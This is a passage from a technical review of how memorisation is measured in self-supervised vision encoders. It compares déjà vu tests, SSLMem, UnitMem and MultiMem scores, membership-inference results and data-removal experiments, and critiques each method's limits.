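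The estimate is more reliable for the whole set than for any one picture. With one target and one reference model, up to about a third of the pictures classed as "memorised" could be classed that way by chance. The reference model was also trained without any of the tested pictures in A, not just the one in question. If A contains several photographs of the same dam, the target model may have learned the connection between that water and that dam from the others.

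With 300,000 training pictures, longer training raised the score from under 10 points after 250 passes to over 30 after 1,000. The score stayed about the same as the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 pictures, but every picture still went through training 1,000 times. That comparison is therefore a poor guide to an encoder like DINOv3, which processed most of its pictures about twice.

A linear probe would not have detected this memorisation. The usual check for overfitting in an encoder is the gap between a probe's accuracy on training pictures and on test pictures. Beyond 250 passes, this gap changed by only a few points while the déjà vu score tripled. When the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 pictures, the gap fell by more than half, but the déjà vu score did not fall with it. Someone relying on the probe would have concluded that the larger dataset had removed most of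 the overfitting.

The probe's test accuracy does not reveal the effect either:

| Training method | Déjà vu score (points) | Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 8.0 | 59.4% |
| Supervised | 8.9 | 61.1% |
| SimCLR | 10.0 | 54.1% |
| DINO | 14.5 | 55.7% |
| Barlow Twins and VICReg | 30.5 to 33.2 | 54.4% to 55.2% |

BYOL, like DINO, trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, and Barlow Twins is closely related to VICReg. Probes do about equally well on the SimCLR encoder and the two at the bottom, but the encoders' déjà vu scores differ by a factor of three. The score also depends on the settings within a method. Raising the weight that VICReg puts on matching views cut the score sharply with little effect on probe accuracy, and the recommended weight is close to the one with the worst score.

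### The encoder or the projection head?

The déjà vu scores in that table come from the output of the projection head, which people normally discard, while the probe accuracies come from the encoder's own output. When Meehan and colleagues repeated the test on each layer of VICReg's three-layer head, they found most of the memorisation in the last two layers and almost none at the encoder's output.

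The high VICReg scores are therefore weak evidence about the part of the network that people use after training. It makes sense that the head shows more of the effect, since the training loss applies directly to its output and rewards it for giving two crops of the same picture the same representation.

SimCLR scored lower than VICReg at the head, but its score hardly changed between the head and the encoder's output, perhaps because its head has only two layers. The nearest neighbours of a patch of water still showed dams when the test used only the SimCLR encoder. Throwing away the head can therefore reduce this kind of memorisation, but does not reliably remove it.

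Meehan and colleagues used labels to fine-tune a VICReg model on the pictures it had already trained on. The score fell during the first few passes, began to rise after five, and had almost returned to its old level after 20.

### What the test needs and what it misses

The public set must have labels and come from the same source as the encoder's training data. Wang and colleagues, who proposed a label-free score for self-supervised encoders, consider the need for labels the biggest limitation, since self-supervised learning is meant to work without them. ImageNet already has labels, but if the encoder was trained on billions of web images, someone would have to label a large sample.

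Wang and colleagues also object that the test relies on cropping, which not all methods use. SimCLR and VICReg train on pairs of crops, so their training directly rewards representing a piece of background similarly to the object beside it. A method trained another way might store just as much about a picture without linking the background to the object, and its low déjà vu score would be misleading.

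Their third objection is that the test assumes one class per picture. A street scene with a bus, two cyclists and a dog has no single correct class, and people also use encoders for segmentation and depth estimation, which do not assign one class to each picture.

Meehan and colleagues tested only pictures with a patch of background at least 100 pixels on each side, which excluded images such as a close-up of a bee that fills the frame. They also tried a version that needs no boxes and uses the lower left corner of each picture instead. Its scores followed the same trends but were somewhat lower, probably because some corners contained part of the object, so the reference model could identify it too.

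The test can also miss memorisation when a picture's background is informative. If the reference model can predict "basketball" from the court, the picture counts as correlated, even if the target model has memorised that particular court and ball. As with the memorisation score for labels, a low result shows only that memorisation was not needed for the right answer.

*Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) partly answers the objection about single classes. It tests models trained on captioned pictures for individual objects, and a picture can have any number of these. According to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), the method takes the caption of a training picture, finds the public pictures closest to it in the model's representation, and uses the objects in them to guess what the training picture contains. It measures memorisation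 by how much better these guesses are than those from a reference model. But in their work on captioned pictures, Wang and colleagues point out that a list of objects still omits spatial relationships and visual patterns, which a model may also memorise.

### Doing without a second encoder

The original test cannot measure an encoder that someone else has trained on all the available data, because there is no reference model and no data is left to train one. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference model with an ordinary classifier, which estimates how well anyone could guess the object from the background by correlation alone.

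In one version they train a ResNet-50, with labels, to name the object from a background crop. It trains on 300,000 ImageNet pictures, and the test uses 300,000 others, so the classifier cannot have memorised the answers. In the other version, a program lists the things visible in the background, and a simple formula called naive Bayes combines them:

P(object | background) = P(object) × Πₖ [ P(tagₖ | object) / P(tagₖ) ]

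Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows a microwave, the tag "kitchen" is 60 times as common in the backgrounds of microwaves as in backgrounds generally, and "stove" is ten times as common. For a background with both tags, the formula gives a probability of 0.001 × 60 × 10 = 0.6, so "microwave" is a good guess without any memorisation. If an encoder's output leads to the guess "microwave" when the background is a plain wall, for which the formula gives a tiny probability, memorisation is the more likely explanation.

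For VICReg and Barlow Twins encoders trained on 300,000 pictures, the ResNet-50 version gave overall déjà vu scores close to those of the original test. For individual pictures, however, different reference models agreed only about 40% of the time on which backgrounds give away the object, even among three self-supervised ones. A list of memorised pictures made with a single reference model is therefore not very reliable, whether that model is an encoder or a classifier.

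The result also depends on how good the classifier is. If the classifier misses a real connection between background and object, the test counts that connection as memorisation. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues gave naive Bayes more tags per picture, its predictions became more accurate and the encoders' déjà vu scores fell, even though the encoders had not changed.

This method allowed Kokhlikyan and colleagues to test publicly released versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO, which had trained on all of ImageNet. These had memorised less than the versions trained on 300,000 pictures. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suspect that the larger training set is the reason, but Meehan and colleagues had found almost no effect of size between 100,000 and 500,000 pictures. The effect may appear only in larger sets, or the released models may differ in other ways, such as the length of training. The read-out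 also differs slightly, because the released encoders had trained on the 500,000 labelled ImageNet pictures used to find neighbours, whereas the target model in the original test had not.

For models trained with captions, Kokhlikyan and colleagues use an existing text model as the reference. The text model finds public pictures with similar captions and guesses the objects from those pictures. This saves a good deal of computation, since one training run on 40 million captioned pictures took about ten days on 32 processors. They measure memorisation as the share of pictures where the tested model's guesses are more precise than the reference's, minus the share where they are less precise.

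When both tests used ten neighbouring pictures to predict ten objects, the original gave a score of 0.06 and the lower-compute test gave 0.07. When they used 100 neighbours to predict every object, the original gave 0.054 and the lower-compute test gave between 0.19 and 0.22, depending on the neighbour search method. The lower-compute test can therefore overstate memorisation about fourfold under settings that hardly change the original's score.

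## What can replace the label when an encoder is tested by leaving examples out?

The main replacement so far is the distance between an encoder's representations of two views of the same picture. Self-supervised training tends to bring these representations together, so a researcher can check whether they are closer in an encoder trained with the picture than in one trained without it. This test detects only memorisation that changes the distance.

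### Two attempts from 2021

Sadrtdinov, Chirkova and Lobacheva (2021), in *On the Memorization Properties of Contrastive Learning*, adapted Arpit and colleagues' method for finding which examples a classifier learns easily. They counted a picture as recognised when SimCLR, given one altered copy of it, picked out the other altered copy from the 511 candidates in a batch. They trained 30 networks on CIFAR-10, starting from different random weights, and tracked how often the networks recognised each of 1,000 training pictures, averaging over ten random alterations of each.

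If all pictures were equally hard, recognition rates would differ between pictures only by chance. The rates differed far more than that in classifiers trained on true labels. They differed much less in SimCLR, where their spread looked similar to that of classifiers trained on random labels. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that SimCLR in effect makes each picture its own class, which the network has to memorise as it would a random label.

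This resemblance is weak evidence of memorisation. The averaging hides large differences between views of the same picture, some of which were very easy for the networks to match and others very hard. When the views of each picture were fixed in advance, SimCLR's rates were spread about as widely as an ordinary classifier's. All 30 networks also trained on every picture, so a high rate could come from patterns learned on other pictures.

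Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *EncoderMI*, did compare pictures that an encoder had trained on with pictures it had not. EncoderMI is a membership inference attack with three steps:

1. Make ten views of the picture in question.
2. Run them through the encoder and compute the cosine similarity of every pair, which gives 45 numbers.
3. Sort the numbers and pass them to a small classifier that answers "member" or "non-member".

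The attacker trains that classifier using a shadow encoder, whose training pictures the attacker knows because the attacker trained it. Against an encoder trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack was right 91.4% of the time when the attacker knew the data source, architecture and training method, and 86.2% when the attacker knew none of them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and an attack that treated the representation as a list of class probabilities scored 50.7%. Three attacks on a classifier built on top of the encoder scored between 52.8% and 55.1%, even though one of them used the pictures' true labels.

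The attack was right 66 to 75% of the time on OpenAI's CLIP, but that test has a flaw. Liu and colleagues did not know which pictures CLIP had trained on, so they used web photographs as likely members of the training set and pasted pairs of photographs together to make pictures that were certainly not in it. Two crops of a pasted picture can show entirely different scenes, which would make their representations less similar than usual even if CLIP had memorised nothing.

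The attack also works much better on some encoders than on others. *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three versions of MoCo, a contrastive method, using CIFAR-10. The attack was right 49.4% of the time on the first version, which is about chance, 60.7% on the second and 96.0% on the third. Liu and colleagues got 91.4% on the first version, which is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' result. Sun and colleagues trained a larger network and used 20,000 pictures instead of 10,000. Larger training sets make the attack less accurate, but probably not by that much.

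Even a reliable attack would not measure how much an encoder had memorised about a picture. Two views of a clear blue sky will have similar representations in nearly any encoder, whether or not it trained on that sky. Measuring what training on the picture added requires a second encoder that did not train on it.

### Alignment loss and the SSLMem score

Wang and colleagues added that second encoder in 2024, in a score they call SSLMem. It starts from the alignment loss of an encoder f on a picture x:

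L(f, x) = E[ d(f(x′), f(x″)) ]

Here x′ and x″ are two random views of x, d is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between their representations, and E is the average over many pairs of views. The memorisation score is then

m(x) = average of L(g, x) over encoders g trained without x − average of L(f, x) over encoders f trained with x

The "without" term comes first, the reverse of the order in the label-based score, because here a lower number is the better result.

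The method avoids the rotation problem because it compares views only within a single encoder, and rotating all of an encoder's output leaves the distances between views unchanged. It also doesn't require a known correct representation of each picture, only the assumption that views of the same picture should be close together. SimCLR and DINO train for this directly, though on the output of the projection head. MAE does so indirectly, by rebuilding the same picture from different sets of visible patches.

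Suppose that researchers measured these alignment losses for two pictures:

| Picture | Trained without it | Trained with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Typical | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

After training, the views of the typical picture are closer together than those of the rare one. The typical picture still has a far lower score, because its views were already close together in encoders trained without it. A low alignment loss by itself is therefore not a sign of memorisation.

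Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model. They assume that training brings any two views of a training picture to within a distance c. A crop of an ordinary bee may look just like a crop of another bee, so a chain of views of other training pictures can link two views of the ordinary bee. If the chain passes through b pictures, the triangle inequality keeps those two views within b × c of each other. With c = 0.1 and three pictures, the distance is at most 0.3, even for an encoder that never trained on this bee. The blurred bee looks like nothing else in the dataset, so no chain connects its views, and nothing limits how far apart they are until the encoder trains on it. By the same argument, a near-duplicate in the training set would hide memorisation, as it does with labels.

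### Two encoders instead of thousands

The definition requires training many encoders with and without each picture, which would take far too much computation. Wang and colleagues instead train one pair, f and g, and leave out thousands of pictures at once. For CIFAR-10, both encoders train on the same 40,000 pictures. Only f trains on another 5,000, the candidates, and only g trains on a different 5,000.

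Wang and colleagues replaced the candidates in g's training set with 5,000 other pictures, so that both encoders had 45,000 training pictures. They found that when the candidates were removed without being replaced, g had 10% less data and aligned views less well in general, which would have raised every score.

After 600 passes through the data, they scale every representation to length 1, so that an encoder cannot reduce its distances just by making all its numbers smaller. They compute the alignment losses from five random views of each picture and subtract f's loss from g's. They then divide all the differences by their range (the largest minus the smallest) and average over the candidates. They repeat the procedure with three random seeds.

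For an MAE encoder, the mean scores were as follows. The last group consists of 5,000 pictures from the test set.

| Pictures | In f's training set? | In g's training set? | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Yes | No | 0.307 |
| Shared | Yes | Yes | −0.001 |
| Replacements | No | Yes | −0.312 |
| Unseen | No | No | 0.100 |

The first three results are expected if training on a picture brings its views closer together. The candidates score well above zero, the replacements score equally far below it, and the shared pictures score zero.

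Changing the split made little difference. With a SimCLR encoder and the total held at 45,000 pictures, the mean was 0.337 with 2,500 candidates, 0.339 with 5,000 and 0.325 with 10,000. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two encoders should share at least 80% of the original dataset. But the drop to 0.325 is only slightly larger than the variation between seeds, and the scaling could have caused it, because a larger group usually contains more extreme pictures, which widens the range and lowers the mean.

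The choice of views matters somewhat more. The mean score was 0.339 with the alterations that SimCLR uses in training, 0.321 with random noise, 0.308 with a quarter turn and 0.298 with colour removed. Wang and colleagues call these differences not significant, but the gap between 0.339 and 0.298 is about four times the larger of the two standard deviations between seeds. Scores from studies that used different views are therefore not strictly comparable.

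### Pictures that should score zero

The odd result in that table is the unseen pictures' average score of 0.100, a third of the candidates' mean. It should be about zero, because neither encoder trained on these pictures and both had the same training procedure and amount of data. With 5,000 pictures, chance variation between pictures cannot explain the difference. Wang and colleagues point out that both encoders trained on the shared pictures and neither trained on the unseen ones. This is a reason for the unseen pictures' scores to vary more, but it does not explain why their average is above zero.

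One of the encoders may simply be better at aligning new pictures. If f had an advantage of 0.10 on new pictures and the two encoders were equal on pictures they had trained on, the candidates' mean should be about 0.10 larger in absolute value than the replacements' mean. The two means are almost the same size. Dividing each group by its own range could produce this pattern, since a small but consistent advantage looks large when divided by a small range. Whatever the cause, a score of 0.1 for a single picture is not good evidence that the encoder memorised it.

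Using one pair of encoders also makes individual scores noisy. The test statistics that Wang and colleagues report imply that scores have a standard deviation of about 0.12 among the shared pictures and 0.21 among the candidates. A shared picture's true score is zero, so 0.12 is a rough estimate of the error in any one score. An error of that size would account for about 30% of the variance among the candidates. The averages are reliable enough, but two candidates whose scores differ by 0.1 could easily swap ranks with another pair of encoders.

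More seeds would reduce this noise, but they would not isolate the effect of each candidate, because encoder g is trained on none of the 5,000. If four candidates show the same unusual kind of boat, f can learn from three of them how to align the fourth, and that benefit raises the fourth's memorisation score. Feldman and Zhang's random subsets also leave out many pictures at once, but the combination differs for each network, so such effects partly average out.

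### What dividing by the range does

Dividing by the range keeps the scores between −1 and 1, but it lets the most extreme pictures affect every other picture's score. Suppose five candidates have raw differences of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60. Their mean is 0.20 and their range is 0.55, so the reported average is 0.36. If the encoder memorises the last picture twice as strongly, its difference rises to 1.20. The raw mean rises to 0.32, but the range rises to 1.15, so the reported average falls to 0.28.

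If every raw difference were ten times as large, the reported average would stay the same. Two training methods can therefore both average 0.3 while memorising very different amounts. This may partly explain why the main averages in the 2024 paper all lie between 0.27 and 0.36, across four datasets and several combinations of method and architecture.

The scaled average still responds to some changes. When Wang and colleagues trained an MAE encoder with differential privacy, which limits the effect of any single picture, the average fell from 0.307 to 0.182, and to 0.107 under a stricter setting. As the effect of training on a picture shrinks, random differences between the encoders make up more of the range. The stricter setting brought the average to about the level of the unseen pictures in the earlier test, which suggests little measurable memorisation was left, but it also cut linear-probe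 accuracy by more than half.

A later paper from the same group, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, replaced the range with a ratio for each picture:

m′(x) = [L(g, x) − L(f, x)] / [L(g, x) + L(f, x)]

This gives 0.60/1.20 = 0.50 for the rare picture in the example and 0.05/0.45 = 0.11 for the typical one. A picture's score no longer depends on the other pictures. But very small distances can give high scores. A picture whose views are 0.02 apart in one encoder and 0.01 apart in the other gets 0.33, though the difference would hardly matter for any downstream task.

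### Memorisation that leaves the distances unchanged

An encoder can learn something about a picture without bringing its views closer together. Suppose g represents two views of the blurred bee as points on a circle at 10 and 30 degrees, close to the flies. Training on the photograph moves both views by 90 degrees, to 100 and 120, close to the other bees. The views are 0.35 apart in both cases, so the score is zero despite the move. A label-based test would show the change if a probe's prediction went from "fly" to "bee".

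SSLMem also discards the length of a representation, because it scales every representation to length 1. Sun and colleagues found that this length can reveal whether a picture was in the training set. In an encoder trained with MoCo v2, pictures from outside the training set had longer representations on average, and the gap lasted throughout training. Their attack fits one bell curve to the lengths of known members and another to those of non-members, then checks which curve better fits the length for a new picture. On CIFAR-10 the attack was right 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.7% for EncoderMI, which uses only similarities between views. With MoCo v3, EncoderMI did better, at 96.0% to 90.7%. Encoders trained in different ways apparently show different traces of their training pictures, and SSLMem measures only one of them.

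The score also covers more of the encoder's output than most downstream tasks use. A vision transformer outputs one list of numbers for the whole picture and one for each patch. Wang and colleagues join these lists into one, which has 49,344 numbers for their smallest transformer. This makes the score independent of any particular task, but a linear probe for classification uses only the 192 numbers for the whole picture, so nearly all of the distance comes from output that the probe doesn't use. The same patch position also shows different parts of the picture in different crops, which may add to the distance for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

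*Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* takes another approach that needs no second encoder. Its UnitMem score looks at single units, meaning neurons or channels:

UnitMem = (a_max − a_rest) / (a_max + a_rest)

For a given unit, a_max is its average activation on views of the picture that activates it most, and a_rest is its average activation over all the other pictures. A unit with an a_max of 0.9 and an a_rest of 0.1 has a UnitMem score of 0.8. UnitMem can be tested with a positive control that needs no labels. Wang and colleagues took a trained encoder, trained two individual units further on one test picture, and found that UnitMem rose for both.

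The control shows that the score rises when a unit becomes specific to one picture, but not that every unit with a high score has memorised something. If a dataset contains only one picture of a fire, a unit that detects flames will score highly, even though it would respond just as well to new pictures of fires. Ruling this out requires a comparison with an encoder trained without the picture, which UnitMem was meant to avoid.

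### The disagreement over MAE

Wang and colleagues also ran the déjà vu test on the same training methods they tested with SSLMem. The déjà vu test checks whether an encoder can identify a hidden object from its background.

| Method | SSLMem, CIFAR-10 | Déjà vu, CIFAR-10 | SSLMem, ImageNet | Déjà vu, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.307 | 27.4% | 0.271 | 21.3% |
| DINO | 0.334 | 25.5% | 0.309 | 20.1% |
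| VICReg | 0.334 | 25.2% | 0.311 | 20.6% |

SSLMem ranks MAE lowest on both datasets, but the déjà vu test ranks it highest. Wang and colleagues suspect that this disagreement comes from how MAE trains. MAE hides most of each picture, so it has to learn strong connections between fragments of background and the object, and the déjà vu test measures these connections. The other methods alter pictures in ways that the test cannot exploit as well.

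That explanation is plausible, but the difference it accounts for may be smaller than the rankings suggest. The déjà vu percentages are only one or two points apart. On ImageNet, MAE is 0.7 points ahead of VICReg, whose result varies by 1.1 points between runs. The SSLMem gap on ImageNet is clearer, but it is calculated from averages that have been divided by the range.

With the per-picture ratio, that gap nearly disappears. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* reports 0.274 for the last block of an MAE transformer trained on ImageNet and 0.271 for DINO. The researchers also stopped training early where necessary so that both encoders had a linear-probe accuracy of about 60%. In the 2024 comparison with SSLMem, DINO's accuracy was 68%. MAE's low ranking in that comparison could therefore come from the scaling or from comparing it with an encoder that had learned more.

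A third possibility is that SSLMem gives lower scores to methods that do not directly train views to match. MAE's loss compares pixels, and CLIP's compares pictures with captions. CLIP's image encoder also scored lower than a self-supervised encoder (0.209 against 0.279) when Wang and colleagues applied SSLMem to both in their work on captioned pictures. Either method could store a lot about a picture without moving its views much closer together. Testing this would require pictures that an encoder has certainly memorised, such as the random-noise pictures that would work as a control for MAE.

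### Matching a picture with its sound and text

The newest score of this kind covers models that train on several types of data at once. *MultiMem* (Wang, Boenisch and colleagues, 2026) extends the score for captioned pictures to examples with any number of parts, such as a video's images, sound and caption. It adds up the similarities between all the parts, subtracts the similarities to unrelated examples as before, and compares the result for a model trained with the example to the result for one trained without it.

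The subtraction addresses a weakness in SSLMem, whose alignment loss would be close to zero for a useless encoder that gave nearly the same output for every picture. Subtracting the similarity to unrelated examples cancels most of that effect. The average also stayed between 0.405 and 0.409 as the number of candidates varied from 500 to 2,000. But the method still uses one model of each kind, so individual scores are probably noisy here as well.

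In one experiment, Wang and colleagues applied both scores to AudioCLIP, a model that trains on sounds, images and text. They trained it once normally and once with random noise added to all three kinds of representation:

| Score | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| MultiMem, all three types together | 0.332 | 0.264 |
| SSLMem, sounds | 0.188 | 0.236 |
| SSLMem, images | 0.191 | 0.262 |
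| SSLMem, text | 0.210 | 0.269 |

The noise reduced memorisation by a fifth as measured by MultiMem, but increased it by 26 to 37% as measured by the other score. Wang and colleagues treat the MultiMem result as the one that matters, because retrieval also improved and MultiMem takes all the types of data into account. Both scores compare models trained with and without the same examples, so they must disagree because they measure different things in each model. MultiMem measures how well an example's sound, image and text match, while the other score measures how well two views of the same image match. Noise made the first kind of match depend less on having trained on the example, and the second kind depend on it more.

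## Do encoders memorise the same examples as classifiers, and does it help them?

Encoders trained without labels and classifiers both tend to memorise unusual pictures, but the order from most to least memorised differs between them. Removing the most memorised pictures from an encoder's training data makes it worse at a range of tasks, although this does not prove that memorising them was useful. Models trained on captioned pictures, by contrast, often seem to improve when they memorise less.

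### Comparing the rankings

Wang and colleagues, who introduced SSLMem in 2024, first checked whether it picks out the same pictures as a label-based score in the same networks. They trained two ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with labels, but included the 5,000 candidate pictures in the training data of only one. The label-based score was the difference between the two networks' output probabilities for each candidate. They then removed the final layer of each network and computed SSLMem, which measures how much closer together a picture's views become when a network trains on that picture.

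The two lists of the 200 highest-scoring candidates had 88 pictures (44%) in common, while two random lists would share about 8 (4%). The two scores' rankings of those pictures were much less similar, with a Kendall correlation of 0.19. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so here about 60% of pairs were in the same order and 40% were in opposite orders.

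Some of the overlap may be accidental, because both scores came from the same pair of networks and any quirk of that pair affects both. The networks were also trained with labels, so the result compares two scores but doesn't show what an encoder memorises without labels. To find out, Wang and colleagues ranked the 5,000 candidates by SSLMem in four self-supervised encoders (two trained with DINO, one with MAE and one with SimCLR) and two supervised networks.

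| Rankings compared | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|
| Two self-supervised encoders | 0.21 to 0.26 |
| A self-supervised encoder and a supervised network | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Supervised networks trained for 10 and 100 passes | 0.13 |

They conclude that self-supervised encoders memorise similar pictures to one another, but rather different ones from those supervised networks memorise. The last row weakens this conclusion, because the two supervised networks had the same architecture, data and labels, yet their rankings agreed only slightly more than a supervised ranking agrees with a self-supervised one.

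Noise in the scores could explain much of this. It makes up roughly 30% of the variance in MAE's scores, so two repeats of the MAE experiment would probably give rankings with a Kendall correlation of about 0.5. If the other self-supervised methods are equally noisy, and noise alone explains why the two supervised rankings differ, correcting for it would give an underlying Pearson correlation of about 0.5 among self-supervised encoders and about 0.4 between them and supervised networks, which is a small gap. Alternatively, training for longer may change which pictures a network memorises, in which case the length of training could matter about as much as the labels. Running the same supervised training twice would help distinguish these explanations.

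Labels probably affect which examples a model memorises. A classifier has trouble fitting a clear picture of a fly labelled "bee", while an encoder trained without labels can represent it easily. But CIFAR-10 has few labelling mistakes, so they can't account for much of the disagreement between encoders and classifiers.

### Where each kind of model memorises

In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang and colleagues measured memorisation inside the network as well as at its output. Their LayerMem score is the per-picture ratio version of SSLMem, computed from one layer's output and averaged over many pictures. In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the score rose from 0.091 after the first of eight convolutional layers to 0.308 after the last. Because each layer works on the output of the one before, they also subtracted the previous layer's score to measure how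 much each layer added. Each layer after the first added a similar amount, between 0.027 and 0.034. The sixth added the most, although the seventh and eighth have twice as many weights.

This resembles what Maini and colleagues found in classifiers, where the information needed to produce wrong labels was spread over many layers. In a vision transformer trained with MAE, the fully connected layers added about twice as much to the score as the attention layers. In a standard transformer, the fully connected layers also have about twice as many weights, which may fully explain the difference.

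The pictures a network memorises most vary by layer. In the ResNet, the seventh and eighth layers shared 94 of their 100 most memorised pictures, while the first and eighth shared only 16. Comparing an encoder with a classifier at their last layers may therefore give a different answer than comparing them at earlier layers.

UnitMem, the group's score for single units, is high when one picture activates a unit far more than the others do. Their second score, ClassMem, makes the same comparison using a unit's average activation on each class. They trained one ResNet on CIFAR-100 with SimCLR and another with labels, stopping the supervised training early so that the two networks had similar probe accuracy. ClassMem rose sharply in the later layers of the supervised network. In SimCLR it rose only slightly and stayed below UnitMem in every layer. They conclude that SimCLR's units memorise single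 pictures, while the later units of a classifier memorise classes.

The finding about classes is more convincing than the one about single pictures. A unit's highest activation on one picture can never be lower than its highest class average, which favours UnitMem in any comparison. UnitMem can also be high for a unit that detects a whole class. Suppose a unit responded equally to every bee in CIFAR-100 and to nothing else. It would be active on 1% of the pictures, and its UnitMem would be (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) = 0.98. Wang and colleagues checked for something like this by measuring UnitMem on cars, trucks and planes, nearly all of which have wheels. Some units still scored highly, so they were not simply detecting wheels, but they could have been detecting a rarer feature.

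A comparison with SSLMem gives better evidence that UnitMem tracks memorisation. In the last layer, average UnitMem was 0.52 on the 50 pictures with the highest SSLMem scores and 0.25 on the 50 with the lowest. But unusual pictures could raise each score for a separate reason. Training with differential privacy lowered the average UnitMem but left some units with high scores. Those units may have learned rare features from several pictures.

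Wang and colleagues also switched off 10% of the units in a SimCLR encoder. Probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.4% to 49.2% when they chose the units with the highest UnitMem, to 56.8% with randomly chosen units and to 62.6% with the lowest-scoring units. The most selective units matter for recognition, but the experiment does not show that memorisation helps, because these units would matter just as much if they detected rare features that also occur in new pictures.

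The group suspected that memorising classes makes a supervised network less useful on other datasets. After training on CIFAR-100, the supervised network had a probe accuracy 0.7 points higher than SimCLR's on that dataset and 0.6 to 2.6 points lower on three others. Only the 2.6-point difference, on the photograph dataset STL-10, clearly exceeds the variation between runs.

### Removing memorised pictures from an encoder's training

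The main evidence that memorisation helps encoders comes from the 2024 paper on SSLMem. Wang and colleagues trained an encoder on about 100,000 ImageNet pictures, removed the most memorised 10,000 or 20,000, and trained again. For comparison, they removed the same number at random. They tested the encoders with linear probes on three sets of photographs and by fine-tuning them for segmentation and depth estimation.

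| Task | Nothing removed | 10,000 memorised removed | 10,000 random removed | 20,000 memorised removed | 20,000 random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 68.2% | 64.3% | 66.8% | 58.9% | 62.9% |
| Food, accuracy | 59.0% | 55.2% | 56.8% | 50.1% | 53.1% |
| Flowers, accuracy | 60.1% | 56.3% | 58.1% | 51.5% | 55.3% |
| Segmentation, mean overlap | 45.4 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 43.8 | 44.4 |
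| Depth, typical error | 0.289 | 0.295 | 0.292 | 0.311 | 0.302 |

The overlap figure is the area where the predicted and true regions coincide, divided by the area covered by at least one of them, averaged over classes. Higher is better for overlap, and lower is better for depth.

Removing memorised pictures lowered performance more than removing random ones on every task. On ImageNet, removing 20,000 memorised pictures lowered accuracy by 9.3 points, compared with 5.3 for random ones. The differences on segmentation and depth are much smaller, perhaps because fine-tuning on a new task makes up for some of what the encoder lost. The paper describes the encoder in the first three rows as an MAE, but elsewhere it reports ImageNet accuracies of 60.4% for MAE and 68.2% for DINO, so the description may be wrong.

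Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with MAE encoders trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, they removed up to 16,000 of 25,000 training pictures, and the two encoders used for scoring had no training pictures in common. The group warns that such a design makes it hard to trace differences between the encoders to single pictures, so these rankings are probably less reliable than the usual ones.

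It is hard to say what caused the damage, because removing a picture also removes any general features the encoder could have learned from it. Highly memorised pictures are unusual, so removing 20,000 of them leaves a less varied training set than removing 20,000 at random. Feldman and Zhang avoided this problem with classifiers by checking which test pictures the classifiers became less accurate on.

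The encoder experiments do not include a test like that, and their results seem to point to lost features. Wang and colleagues treat the worse performance on other datasets as their most important result, because it means memorised pictures help beyond the data the encoder trained on. But an unusual ImageNet picture is unlikely to have a near-duplicate in a flower dataset. If removing it makes the encoder worse at flowers, the encoder has more likely lost a general feature, such as a texture or an unusual viewpoint, than a stored picture.

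### Difficult pictures in contrastive learning

Two studies of contrastive learning found that encoders can do without many difficult examples, or even improve without them. Joshi and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Data-Efficient Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, kept the pictures whose views most resemble those of other pictures in the same class and dropped the rest. SimCLR lost no accuracy on later tasks when they dropped 20% of CIFAR-100 or 40% of either STL-10 or TinyImageNet. The pictures that helped contrastive learning most were ones that classifiers learn easily and rarely forget, and that contribute least to supervised learning.

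Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* that SimCLR did as well or better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and TinyImageNet after they removed a suitable share of difficult pictures. They also created difficult pictures by blending CIFAR-10 images at the pixel level. Probe accuracy fell as the share of blended pictures increased from 10% to 20%, and rose again when they removed the blended pictures, even though this left less data.

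Their explanation treats contrastive learning as a way of sorting pictures into clusters. A cat that looks like a dog can pull the two clusters together, and a probe then has trouble separating cats from dogs in general. They prove a bound of the form

probe error ≤ 4δ/(1 − q) + 8δ

where δ is the chance that a view does not reveal the picture's label. The value of q depends on how similar pictures are:

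without difficult pictures: q = (1 − α) / [(1 − α) + nα + nrβ]

with them: q = [(1 − α) + r(γ − β)] / [(1 − α) + nα + nrβ + n_d r(γ − β)]

There are r + 1 classes with n views each, of which n_d are difficult. Two views from the same class have similarity α, two from different classes have β, and two difficult views from different classes have γ, which lies between β and α. With ten classes, 100 views per class, ten difficult views per class, α = 0.5, β = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, q is 0.008 without difficult views and 0.019 with them. The bound rises only from 12.03% to 12.08%. A higher upper bound also does not prove that the error is higher, so the blending experiment is better evidence than the theory.

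These results do not flatly contradict those on memorised pictures, because a picture can be difficult without being memorised. Zhang and colleagues study pictures that resemble another class. Such a picture may have a low SSLMem score, since the encoder already learns to bring the picture's views together from similar pictures in the training set. The blurred bee resembles nothing else and would have a high score.

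That distinction explains the earlier study less well. Joshi and Mirzasoleiman keep typical pictures, so they probably drop many that an encoder would memorise. The training method may matter more. Wang and colleagues describe all their removal experiments as using MAE. MAE never compares one picture with another, so an odd picture cannot pull clusters together. Repeating the removals with SimCLR, using SSLMem to choose the pictures, would show whether memorised pictures help contrastive encoders too.

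### Limiting memorisation during training

Instead of removing pictures, Wang and colleagues also changed the loss so that an MAE encoder would memorise less:

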